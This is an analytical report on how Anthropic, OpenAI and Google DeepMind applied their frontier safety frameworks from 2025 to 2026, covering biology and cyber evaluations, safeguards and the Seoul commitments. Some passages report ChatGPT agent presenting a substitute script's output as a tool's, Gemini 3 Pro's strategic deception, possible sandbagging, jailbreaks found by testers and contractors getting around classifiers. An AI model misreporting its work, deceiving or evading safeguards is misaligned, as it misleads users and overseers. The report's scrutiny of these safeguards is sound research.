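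Critics replied that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the footnote covered. If "systems that process model weights" meant anything less restricted than a secure interface, the footnote might cover a large share of the technical staff. The change could then weaken protection against outsiders too, because criminals often break in by hijacking an employee's account. Critics also argued that a thief might take the weights for their commercial value and let them spread, or that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

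Anthropic's argument is partly persuasive for Opus 4. A novice who wants a weapon is unlikely to be an Anthropic engineer, and stolen weights would help that novice only if they spread. But in its report on the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic had given this danger as a reason for protecting the weights, warning that their theft would allow the long, unmonitored conversations its safeguards were meant to prevent.

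The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic had broken its own rules for a time. It would have done so if it concluded before 14 May that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 while its controls met only the new wording. But it may have complied throughout, for example by using temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. No public evidence settles the question. Anthropic did lower a requirement just before it had to meet it, and outsiders had no way to check why.

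The wording was disputed again later. Anthropic's models also run in data centers owned by companies such as Amazon and Google, and the post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* started an argument about whether the standard had to protect the weights from people in those data centers. Anthropic's side replied that the May update had put this threat out of scope. Critics answered that "insiders" normally means a company's own employees.

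### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic was also accused of breaking an older promise. In its first policy, in September 2023, it said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The definition was to include dangerous capabilities and tests to warn of them. This was meant to settle the next set of rules before commercial pressure to weaken them built up.

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a capability threshold for state weapons programs, which Anthropic later reworded, and another for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It did not specify the ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic left to "a future update". It also lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised.

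Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date. In October 2024 the company had redefined the safety levels as sets of safeguards instead of categories of model, and had dropped the promise. It added that the current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4, and that the company could not change the policy at will because the board had to approve each revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

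Anthropic did not violate the policy in force in May 2025. It had also tested Opus 4 for ASL-4 capabilities and published the results, which was part of what it had originally promised. But people who had relied on the 2023 promise had reason to complain. Anthropic's main list of policy changes did not mention that it had dropped the promise, and readers had to find this in a separate document showing the edits. More importantly, the company began using ASL-3 without having told anyone what ASL-4 would require it to build.

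### Eleven months without the classifiers

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it weakened several promises but kept its commitment to ASL-3 protections. GovAI noted that the company committed to at least that level at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors did. By then, the blocking classifiers had been off in one part of its systems for about nine months, and Anthropic had not noticed.

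The classifiers had never run on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The company disclosed this gap on 14 August 2026 in its second Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers from its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges on the platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A software flag for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that might have revealed the problem.

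Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor.

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the tests. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse of concern.

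Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Their length is weaker evidence than the search, because contractors averaged more than 2,600 exchanges each and a determined person could have spread a long project over many short chats. The search covered every contractor message, but people read fewer than 100 conversations, so the result depends on Sonnet 5 having recognized the dangerous ones.

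In 2025, Anthropic had written that a period in which the classifiers failed and Claude answered dangerous questions would be worse than a period with a universal jailbreak available, but it expected such failures to be rare. Its bounties and automated attacks tested how well the classifiers worked when they were on, and did not reveal a place where they were off. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was less concerned about this mistake than about how long such mistakes lasted and how large they grew. Anthropic drew a similar lesson, writing that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

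In April 2026, an outside tip had already alerted the company to another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking misuse. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not take any model weights. In August 2026 the company was still protecting its weights only to the ASL-3 standard, and attacks by hostile governments were out of scope.

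## OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as high biological capability, July 2025

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. ChatGPT agent could browse websites, run code and carry out long research tasks for a user. OpenAI had no proof that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon, so it applied the rating as a precaution, as Anthropic had done with ASL-3.

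### The approach to High

In September 2024, OpenAI rated its first reasoning model, o1-preview, Medium for CBRN risks. The model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered the risk only medium because such experts already know a great deal and it believed non-experts could not use the model to create a threat, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*.

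The post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* asked what evidence OpenAI had for its claim about non-experts. OpenAI had not yet tested the claim in a laboratory when it released the model, and was still developing a hands-on test. The immediate release depended on that claim, since a High rating would have prevented it.

OpenAI gave the full o1 model the same rating in December and rated o3-mini Medium in January 2025. The next month, when it released deep research, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. It expected them to cross the High threshold soon.

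When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April, it reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found that neither model reached High in any category. OpenAI still gave them a monitor for dangerous biology requests. According to CADE Project's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, the monitor blocked 98.7 percent of risky prompts in a simulated test, which did not account for people who reword a blocked request and try again.

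On 18 June, OpenAI forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its upcoming models would reach High, and described the safeguards it was preparing. It still placed o3 below the threshold but did not say how far below. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that some of o3's successors would get the High rating, Dataconomy reported.

### The test results

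OpenAI published its evidence in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). It ran four sets of biology questions, mostly on "helpful-only" versions of its models, which it trains not to refuse:

| Questions | Human scores | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | None reported | Above 20% at every stage, like o3 with browsing |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Average 40% | Above the average, but no better than earlier models |
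| 108 questions on fixing failed laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Highest of the models tested, but below both |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by doing the work | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two |

These results gave OpenAI little reason to rate the agent differently from o3. Even the much older GPT-4o beat the human average on the virology questions, and every model tested beat the 63 percent mark on tacit knowledge. Web browsing also made scores harder to interpret, because a model can look up an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI had previously reported 43 percent for o3 on the protocol questions, but lowered that figure after removing more of this contamination.

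Outside experts provided the stronger evidence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found the agent roughly equal to o3 on most tasks but better at those that required combining many sources. On ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. The agent also designed DNA fragments almost perfectly in a programming task and partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen by evading a standard control.

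Other results were less impressive. The agent failed 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed too. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's. It did worse than o3 on two other question sets. However, the product had apparently changed during testing and begun answering after only a few seconds of reasoning, so those scores may be too low.

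Two SecureBio virologists also questioned the agent for about ten hours. They found that it could handle background research, experimental design and practical advice in a single conversation, which gave a clearer path to harm than earlier models had.

OpenAI asked seven more experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the agent. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried, and judged its answers to knowledge questions to be close to a specialist's. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skill and judgment, and some of the agent's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person.

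A separate group from Signature Science, a national security contractor, tested whether the model could help design new biological weapons, a capability relevant to the Critical threshold. The model summarized published work well but gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

### The novice study

OpenAI also tested novices. It recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering, but not biology, and gave each two one-hour quizzes on producing anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. They took one quiz with ChatGPT agent and the other with search engines and other ordinary resources. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

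| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The agent's users scored 5.8 points higher on the abrin quiz and 0.9 points lower on the anthrax quiz. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a gain of 0.6 standard deviations, which it called a large effect. Judging by the spread of the scores, that gain would be about 14 points on abrin and 16 on anthrax.

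OpenAI tested whether the gain exceeded the benchmark and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. A high p-value often means only that a study was too small, but values this close to 1 suggest that the true gain was below the benchmark. A smaller gain is still possible, since the approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −3 to +15 points for abrin and from −13 to +11 for anthrax.

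The study could not show whether the model itself had crossed the High threshold. The novices used a version of the product, and OpenAI treated the study as a test of its safeguards. The novices may have gained little because the model lacked the knowledge to help, because the safeguards blocked useful answers, or because they had only an hour. Anthropic had removed the safeguards in its trial of Claude Opus 4 and given participants up to two days, which made that trial a better test of the model's underlying ability.

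OpenAI also cited the result as evidence that users were unlikely to gain much by collecting dangerous information a little at a time over many sessions. A one-hour quiz is poor evidence for that, especially since OpenAI expected a real attacker to need weeks or months.

### Acting without definitive evidence

OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent had reached the High threshold. It used the High safeguards anyway because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and this one was somewhat better. OpenAI believed that several improvements that each might look minor could together take a model past the threshold.

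This is a sound argument against judging each model only by how much it improves on the last one. But it does not establish where the threshold is, and OpenAI could have made the same argument about o3 in April. By July, OpenAI had stronger evidence from outside experts, but it had no test with a pass mark that the agent had reached and o3 had not.

The Preparedness Framework allowed this decision but did not require it. The Safety Advisory Group recommended the High rating but could have left the agent unrated while it waited for a laboratory study. OpenAI had decided in June to prepare safeguards before such studies were finished, arguing that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs".

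The decision was also easier because OpenAI had been working on the safeguards for more than a year and had already tried early versions on o3.

### The safeguards

OpenAI's threat model covered novices making known biological threats, as the High threshold required. It also covered experts making them, which the threshold did not require. OpenAI then sorted biological information into three groups. "Weaponization" meant help that had almost no legitimate use, such as help evading the screening of DNA orders. "High risk dual use" meant practical help that could serve either medicine or an attack. "Low risk dual use" meant general scientific explanation.

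OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help with high-risk dual-use work. The agent responded safely to 87.9 percent of difficult prompts written by testers with relevant PhDs, compared with 77.9 percent for o4-mini, but OpenAI still needed other safeguards to catch the unsafe responses.

The next layer was two monitors that ran on all the agent's traffic, including users' messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers. A fast classifier flagged content related to biology and passed it to a slower reasoning model, which determined whether the user could see the answer. The classifier caught 96 percent of biology content in tests. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the reasoning model caught 83.8 percent of the dangerous ones, and about 35 percent of what it flagged was safe. OpenAI accepted these false alarms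 to miss fewer dangerous answers.

OpenAI also used software and human reviewers to search conversations for signs of an attack. It could ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. In a trial, it put two days of its testers' conversations through this process, and staff reviewed and banned every active tester's account.

OpenAI was building a trusted access program for vetted institutions working in areas such as biodefense. Members would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, though the system would still block weaponization. The program was not ready when ChatGPT agent launched, so researchers at first faced the same limits as everyone else.

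Before the release, sixteen experts with relevant PhDs tested the system and made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits. OpenAI fixed these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The research group FAR.AI also tested the system for 40 hours and found three ways past some of the defenses, but none past all of them. FAR.AI warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

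The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. Its testers had an advantage over ordinary attackers because OpenAI let them see its policy text and the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing. The company acknowledged that people might find new universal jailbreaks after launch, and relied on bans, a bounty program and quick fixes to limit the damage.

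### Praise, headlines and doubts

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published Teran's post *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for publishing so much detail. Teran also asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers, and how quickly it could detect an attacker. Teran wrote that the "real test" would be how the protections performed in practice.

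Some news coverage left out the uncertainty. Fortune wrote in its headline that the agent had "the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development", and Semafor ran a similar headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). A month earlier, when OpenAI had only forecast the risk, eWeek published *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. A company that makes a precautionary declaration can therefore expect much the same headlines as for a confirmed danger.

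Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, disputed the claim that the risk is not real because chatbots only repeat what people can find with a search engine. "That may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today," Barak wrote (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*). Barak argued that materials are easier to get for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. An agent without safeguards could make that knowledge easier to get.

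The published evidence supports Barak on knowledge, since the outside experts found the agent's advice close to a specialist's. The evidence is much weaker on laboratory skill, which none of the tests measured directly. In the novice study, people with search engines did about as well as people with the agent. That result fits the sceptics' view, but the safeguards could also explain it.

### Later ratings, up to GPT-6.2

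OpenAI has kept the High rating for its later flagship models. It applied the rating to GPT-5's reasoning model in August 2025 and to all three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three, refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90 percent.

The rating was still precautionary in September 2026, when the company published OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI wrote that further laboratory studies of novices might change its conclusion. It compared Astra with an "indicative threshold" on each of four tests, and counted refusals as correct answers so that safety training would not hide the model's abilities:

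| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the one on tacit knowledge only because of the allowance for refusals. OpenAI was considering retiring that test and the one on unpublished protocols because they might no longer distinguish between strong models.

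OpenAI has not found any model to be Critical in biology. A model would reach that level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. Astra fell short on all four tests for this level, in which it had to predict the results of biological experiments. When predicting which coronaviruses could enter animal cells, its best score was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI called these thresholds preliminary and found them hard to set.

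In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol High as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that either deserved a Critical rating in biology but was not confident, partly because a model might deliberately underperform on the tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological ability.

SecureBio found that, with the separate classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent of requests for help evading DNA screening, where earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. When on, the classifiers had blocked the requests throughout, but SecureBio warned that attackers might get around them and that OpenAI could turn them off for trusted customers.

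## Google finds Gemini past its warning levels but below its danger thresholds, 2025–2026

Google DeepMind's models passed two of the company's alert thresholds in 2025, first for cybersecurity and then for CBRN weapons. In the four sets of results it published between May 2025 and February 2026, the company never declared that a model had reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). It came closest on 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, when it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL for CBRN weapons.

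### What each step requires

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds give enough warning only if models improve fairly smoothly between rounds of tests, so the company runs extra tests when a model's abilities jump.

The size of this safety margin is unclear. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) placed the company's alert thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs, but the April 2026 version of Google's framework described them as "marginally earlier".

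An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, but neither has to delay a release. If a model reaches a CCL, the company must make a safety case before a general release, arguing that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It must also protect the model's weights to a recommended standard or judge that its existing security is adequate. For misuse risks, the company can use the model internally or develop it further without a safety case. It "aims" to inform governments if a model at a CCL poses a serious unresolved risk.

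### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cybersecurity alert threshold in spring 2025. Google DeepMind disclosed this in a model card that it published only after releasing the model. Fortune reported that AI governance experts criticized the delay.

Google DeepMind had given the model two sets of hacking challenges. On the first, which tested the model's ability to attack systems on its own, it solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium and 1 of 13 hard. On the second, it solved 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard. An updated version in May did about as well on the second set. The company concluded that its models might reach the cybersecurity CCL "in the foreseeable future", and planned to test them more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

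Google acknowledged that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave slightly more help with CBRN weapons than a web search. It judged the model to be below the critical capability level (CCL) because the model did not "consistently or completely" get an attacker with few resources through the hardest stages.

That argument was harder to make for Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model had enough technical knowledge in some CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold. It provided uplift at some stages of some routes to harm but left gaps. The card's verdict on the CCL was "More evaluation needed".

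In the meantime, the company added measures to block dangerous answers, monitored use, restricted abusive accounts and tested its defenses against jailbreaks. It also wrote an internal safety case, and its security already met the level the CCL required. In practice, this was a precautionary declaration much like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's for ChatGPT agent, although Google DeepMind did not describe the model as having High capability or place it under a named standard.

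In November, the company reported that further analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met", but it did not publish that analysis. It had reworded the CCL in September and did not specify which wording it had applied.

| Model | Results published | Hard cybersecurity challenges solved | Alert thresholds reached | CCL verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 4 of 12 | Cybersecurity | None reached |
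| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 4 of 12 | Cybersecurity, CBRN | CBRN left open, later "not met" |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 11 of 12 | Cybersecurity | None reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No score in the model card | Cybersecurity | None reached |

### How Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the cybersecurity threshold

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company decides whether a model that has passed a warning level has also reached a danger threshold. To find out how much a model could reduce the cost of carrying out a major cyberattack, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step. It then identified four skills that attackers need: gathering information, building tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden.

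Google DeepMind tests these skills with 50 challenges. The 12 hard ones each cover a single task, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12. On two of those 11 it found an unintended shortcut, but experts read the transcripts and decided it could probably have solved both properly.

The scoring was generous because Gemini 3 Pro got 75 attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. A model that succeeded on 2 percent of its attempts would have a 78 percent chance of solving a given challenge. This scoring suits a safety test, since an attacker can also keep trying, but a score of 11 out of 12 does not mean that the model was reliable.

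Gemini 3 Pro's improvement is also hard to measure. Google DeepMind compared its score with 6 out of 12 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but those models' cards had reported 4. Gemini 3 Pro also had extra tools, including web search, and was allowed more steps. The company acknowledged that these differences prevented a strict comparison and said it cared more about measuring the newest model accurately.

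The company wrote that this result "takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold", but did not give the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert in May with a score of 4, so if the threshold depended only on the hard challenges, it was then at most 4 out of 12, though the company may have raised it since. Gemini 3 Pro had solved almost all the hard challenges, so this test could no longer show how far the model was from the CCL.

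Google DeepMind had expected this and prepared 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack. A typical challenge requires the model to scout a target, exploit a vulnerability, map the network and then exploit a second vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro did not complete any of them. The company called these results preliminary but said they confirmed that the model was below the CCL. Outside testers found that the model worked faster than people on some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones.

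Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 challenges, which is good evidence that it could not carry out a sophisticated attack alone. But the CCL is about uplift, and a model can help a human attacker without carrying out the whole attack. In its threat model, Google DeepMind counts "full or partial automation" of the four skills as a way to make attacks cheaper. Gemini 3 Pro could do nearly all the hard tasks separately, and a person could have planned the attack and connected the steps.

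The company did not publish how far the model got in each simulated attack or how much money it estimated the model would save an attacker, though those figures would have addressed the CCL more directly. The company kept its cybersecurity safeguards in place as a precaution.

### The September 2025 rewrite

The CBRN result for Gemini 3 Pro depended partly on a new definition. In September 2025, Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework, in which it had "sharpened" its CCLs to identify the most critical threats, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Version 2.0, from February, had introduced recommended security levels for the CCLs, as Google DeepMind (2025) explained at the time. The thresholds changed as follows:

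| Risk | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Significant help for a "low-resourced actor", with a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | Uplift for "low to medium resourced actors", with "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Same CCL, plus a lower tracked level |
| Cybersecurity | Separate CCLs for autonomy and uplift | One CCL, for uplift | Same |
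| Manipulation | No CCL | One exploratory CCL | Same |
| AI research | CCLs for uplift and autonomy | CCLs for acceleration and automation | Same |
| Misalignment | Two CCLs, under "deceptive alignment" | Two exploratory CCLs | One tracked level, no CCL |

The CBRN threshold used to depend on how much a model increased an attacker's ability, but it now depends on how much harm would be likely to follow. The new threshold covers attackers with somewhat more resources, which could make it easier to reach. However, a model that is very helpful in theory might stay below it if other obstacles would stop most attacks.

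Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold in August, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the newly defined threshold in November. The new definition is a likelier explanation than a loss of ability, because Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher on one set of laboratory questions and about the same on virology troubleshooting.

Google DeepMind argued that the new threshold was better calibrated to real-world harm. Experts had compared Gemini 3 Pro's answers with what an attacker could find online and concluded that the model mostly saved time. Its answers were generally accurate but lacked the detail an attacker would need. Outside testers found that it might save time for people with technical training but gave others little help, and sometimes made them do worse. The company considered early results from a laboratory trial that compared novices using AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro,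 with novices using only the internet. It called the results a "useful signal" but gave no figures.

These are good reasons to think that Gemini 3 Pro added little danger. However, the company admitted that its estimates of harm were "highly uncertain" because it had little data, and claims about expected harm are harder for outsiders to check than claims about what a model can do. The rewrite also came while the verdict on Deep Think was still open. Google DeepMind kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro even though the alert no longer applied, so the change had little immediate effect on users.

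Version 3.0 also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. A model would reach the threshold if it could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. To test Gemini 3 Pro, Google recruited 610 people. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot, while others read flashcards with arguments about it. Google measured whether their opinions changed and whether they would donate to a cause or sign a petition.

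Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the strongest result, the odds of a change in belief were 3.6 times as high with the chatbot as with the flashcards. Google judged that this was not close to the alert threshold. The study measured effects on people directly, which addressed one of OpenAI's difficulties, but it did not show how those effects would add up across a country.

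### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the tracked levels

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro and again passed the cybersecurity alert threshold. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports that the model still did not provide enough uplift to reach the CCL, but it gives no scores. In Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power to answer, the model was no better at hacking, and it did considerably worse once the company accounted for cost.

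Google described Gemini 3 Pro's information on CBRN weapons as accurate and "occasionally actionable". It called Gemini 3.1 Pro's information "highly accurate and actionable", but concluded that the model was below the danger threshold on the narrower ground that it still failed to give new or complete enough instructions for the critical stages.

Two months later, version 3.1 of the framework introduced the tracked levels. A model reaches the tracked level for CBRN weapons if it creates a material risk of attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. The company must then assess the risk that remains after safeguards and find it acceptable before a general release, but it doesn't have to write a safety case. The framework has no tracked level for cybersecurity, the only area where Gemini models had been past an alert threshold for almost a year.

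The other tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to work out its circumstances and use them. Google DeepMind had previously used almost the same definition for a CCL. It dropped a second, higher CCL for models that could undermine human control even while people monitored their outputs.

The old CCLs were exploratory and had no explicit rules for deciding whether a risk was acceptable, so the change is less of a downgrade than it appears. Under the new version, the company regularly assesses the risks of any model that reaches the tracked level, including those from high-risk uses inside the company. The change added work at the lower level but removed a warning about a more dangerous one.

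Outside testers found Gemini 3 Pro substantially prone to strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind argued that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and awareness. It had solved only 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Gemini 3.1 Pro then succeeded almost every time on three awareness challenges that no earlier model could solve consistently. It was inconsistent on others and no better at stealth, so the company judged that it was still below the alert threshold.

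Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for the three misuse CCLs to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google can still decide that less security is adequate, for example if rivals don't protect similar models any better. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, therefore overstates the commitment when it describes the change as a commitment to a higher standard.

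### Gemini 4 and the AI research thresholds

Google DeepMind has two CCLs for AI that does AI research:

- **Acceleration:** people have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".
- **Automation:** the model can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at about the same cost.

The company recommends Security Level 3 for the first and Level 4 for the second, both stricter than the levels it recommends for its misuse thresholds. It says the whole industry would need to adopt Level 4.

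To get early warning, Google used RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take a person several hours. It left out two of the seven tasks because they required internet access. Gemini 3 Pro got 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five. A score of 1 means performance equal to that of a human expert's solution.

The average score rose from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.96 for Deep Think, 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google still placed every model below the alert threshold.

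Google DeepMind had argued that a model was unlikely to speed up AI progress much as long as its RE-Bench score "remains low". By February 2026, scores were too high for that argument. The benchmark covers only a small part of a researcher's job, so a model can beat the human solutions without being able to replace a team. But once a model beats those solutions, the company needs other evidence that the model is below the CCLs, and its framework allows it to use information about its own rate of progress.

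Google DeepMind made a broader assessment of the risks from automated AI research for Gemini 4 Argon. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), the company found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

These findings are compatible, because automating some tasks need not speed up the whole process if people still have to do the others. But the framework does not define how much acceleration is "substantial", so the company must judge when a model has reached the acceleration CCL. That CCL also provides an unusually late warning, since a model reaches it only after progress has sped up.

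Google was more cautious about who could use Argon for hacking. It first released the model to a select group of cybersecurity defenders through its Fairwind Program, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). This restriction does not mean the model reached the cybersecurity CCL, because Google's framework allows the company to apply safeguards before a model reaches that level.

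## Models released before their safety reports, and the dispute over the Seoul commitments

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its first safety document on the model 22 days later. OpenAI and xAI, which makes the Grok models, also released models in 2025 before reporting on them, and OpenAI decided not to publish a separate report on GPT-4.1. All three companies had signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and in August 2025 a group of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them. The commitments set no deadline for reporting on a model, so the late document is weaker evidence for the accusation than Google's long silence about who outside the company had tested Gemini.

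### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined later.

Only one promise had a date. Each company would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, also has eight numbered paragraphs. Five of them matter most here:

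- **Paragraph I:** assess a frontier model's risks, including "before deploying" it, and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- **Paragraph II:** set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, and monitor how close a model is to them.
- **Paragraph IV:** do not develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.
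- **Paragraph VII:** "provide public transparency on the implementation" of the earlier paragraphs, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
- **Paragraph VIII:** explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of the company's models.

The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices. One was to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and appropriate uses.

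The Seoul commitments do not explicitly require a separate report for each model. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", but they do not define "deploying". Companies later relied on both terms to explain missing reports.

### Who had a framework by the deadline

The deadline was 10 February 2025. The following month, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, listed published frameworks from ten of the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft. Magic and Nvidia had also published frameworks. IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR considered similar but did not count.

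Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing that METR counted as a framework. In a later list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still named all four as companies without one, along with 01.AI and MiniMax.

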